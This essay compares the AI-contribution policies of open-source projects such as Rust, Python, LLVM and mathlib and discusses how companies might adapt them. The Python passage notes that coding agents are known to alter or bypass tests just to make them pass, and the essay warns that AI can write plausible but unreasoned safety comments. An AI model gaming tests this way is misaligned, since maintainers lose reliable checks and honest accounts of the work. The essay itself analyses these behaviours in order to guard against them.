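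The developers of the Rust programming language are stricter about the repository that holds its compiler and standard library. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished, well-tested pull request used to be a sign that somebody had put in effort and understood the code, but reviewers can no longer safely assume this. In August 2026, 1,281 pull requests were open. Nelson writes that the code is in some ways the least important part of a pull request, and that reviewers care more about whether the contributor understands the code and has thought about how it will need to change.

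The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows AI-written code only as an experiment. A reviewer must agree beforehand to look at the code, it must have thorough tests, and both the author and the reviewer must commit to understanding it fully. An AI review may not replace a human one. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period are AI-written, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days.

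The Rust Project's policy mostly bars AI-written code from parts of the compiler that affect soundness. Rust is meant to guarantee that ordinary programs the compiler accepts can't corrupt memory, and a soundness bug breaks that guarantee without warning. The policy lets experienced members of the project make exceptions but strongly discourages them. For doubtful cases, the Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* tells reviewers to keep AI-written code out of places "where wrong code does not look wrong".

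People must also write the public documentation, the compiler's error messages and the comments that explain why risky code is safe. This rule protects the reasoning behind the code, because an AI system can write a plausible safety comment for unsafe code, and a later reader could not tell that nobody had worked through the argument.

Python has the lightest rules of the three. Its *Guidelines for using AI tools* expect authors to review AI output in detail and explain their changes in their own words. The guidelines welcome disclosure but don't require it. They do forbid contributors to alter or bypass an existing test just to make it pass, which coding agents are known to do.

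### Rules about the text

Some of these rules concern the text, such as its length, names, comments and use of existing code, and others concern what the contributor understands. The two kinds need different enforcement, and a company could adopt either without the other.

Rules about the text are the easier kind to copy. Software can enforce many of them, and Caldwell's results suggest that AI reviewers can judge more. But agents can also follow them without anybody having understood the work. For instance, an agent could split a 5,000-line change into fifty small pull requests. Reviewers would have just as much to read and might find it harder to see how the parts fit together. LLVM's golden rule handles this better than a size limit, as long as reviewers apply it to the whole set of pull requests.

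Mathlib's preferences also suit a library that thousands of people build on, and some would be wrong for a safety-critical program. Mathlib's reviewers want general results, while a safety auditor usually wants code that does only what it has to, because every extra ability must also be examined. The longer version of the room-booking function uses a method that would work for any number of bookings, which might please a library's reviewer but gives the auditor more to check.

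A private lemma is a nuisance in mathlib because nobody else can use it, but under Holzmann's rules for spacecraft software, programmers should hide data from as much of the program as possible. Hiding more data would also have helped the engineers who examined Toyota's throttle software.

The rules against duplicated code and unexplained code apply better to other kinds of software. If a faulty routine appears in four places, it needs four repairs, whether it is in a theorem library or a car's software.

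### Rules about understanding

Nobody can tell from the text whether a contributor understands it, so these projects mostly rely on honesty. The Rust Project admits that it can't enforce many of its clauses, but it wants them to be clear enough that nobody can break them unknowingly. The other safeguard is questions, and the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code* suggests some for authors to ask themselves, such as what caused the bug, whether another fix was possible, why the new test triggers the bug, and what they are still unsure about.

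A company is better placed than a volunteer project to ask such questions and insist on answers. It could choose merged changes at random and have their owners explain them without an agent's help. Their explanations would be better evidence that they understood the code than a signed statement. In Balepur's experiment, students who had used a coding agent often got the purpose of their own code wrong.

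The main obstacle to requiring two people to fully understand every change is the number of changes. Anthropic merges as many in less than two hours as mathlib had waiting in September 2025. No company could meet the requirement at that rate, so a company that adopted it would have to make fewer changes or apply it to only part of its code.

Rust's criterion for soundness is a good way to choose that part. Companies such as Anthropic and Vercel already sort changes by risk, mostly meaning how much harm a fault could do. Rust's reviewers also ask whether anyone would notice the fault. A mistake in a price shown to every customer could be expensive, but somebody will probably report it within the hour. But no test catches the timing leak in de Moura's encryption example, and the code looks normal. Human understanding matters most where a fault would be both harmful and hard to see, although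 reviewers may disagree about where that is.

Some of the projects' rules exist because volunteers' time is scarce. A company pays its reviewers and can hire more, so it has less reason to turn work away. The golden rule would still be useful for code where mistakes are dangerous. Under the rule, a new feature is dropped if it isn't worth the effort of a proper review, but a company with a deadline may be tempted to skip the review instead. LLVM also forbids using AI on the simple tasks it reserves for newcomers, so that newcomers learn the code. A company that expects to need engineers who know its systems in ten years has the same interest.

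None of these projects appears to have published evidence that its AI rules reduce faults or speed up later repairs. Rust's experiment collects data on whether people who contribute AI-written code learn and come back, which matters to a community but provides little evidence about safety. The rules reflect the judgement of experienced maintainers, and a company that adopts them should measure the results. It could apply Rust's requirement to some parts of its code but not to comparable parts, then compare how long failures take to diagnose in each.

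Disclosure would have to change the most. When people write nearly all of a project's code, reviewers can use a label on the AI-written changes to decide where to be careful. At a company where AI writes most of the code, most changes would carry the label, so it would be much less useful. A record of which parts a named person has read and can explain, and when that person last did so, would be more informative. Mathematics may soon have something similar for proofs. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is building a registry called Palomar that publishes the exact statement of each checked result, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. An auditor with a record like that for a program could ask the people named in it Rust's questions, starting with the parts where errors are hard to see.
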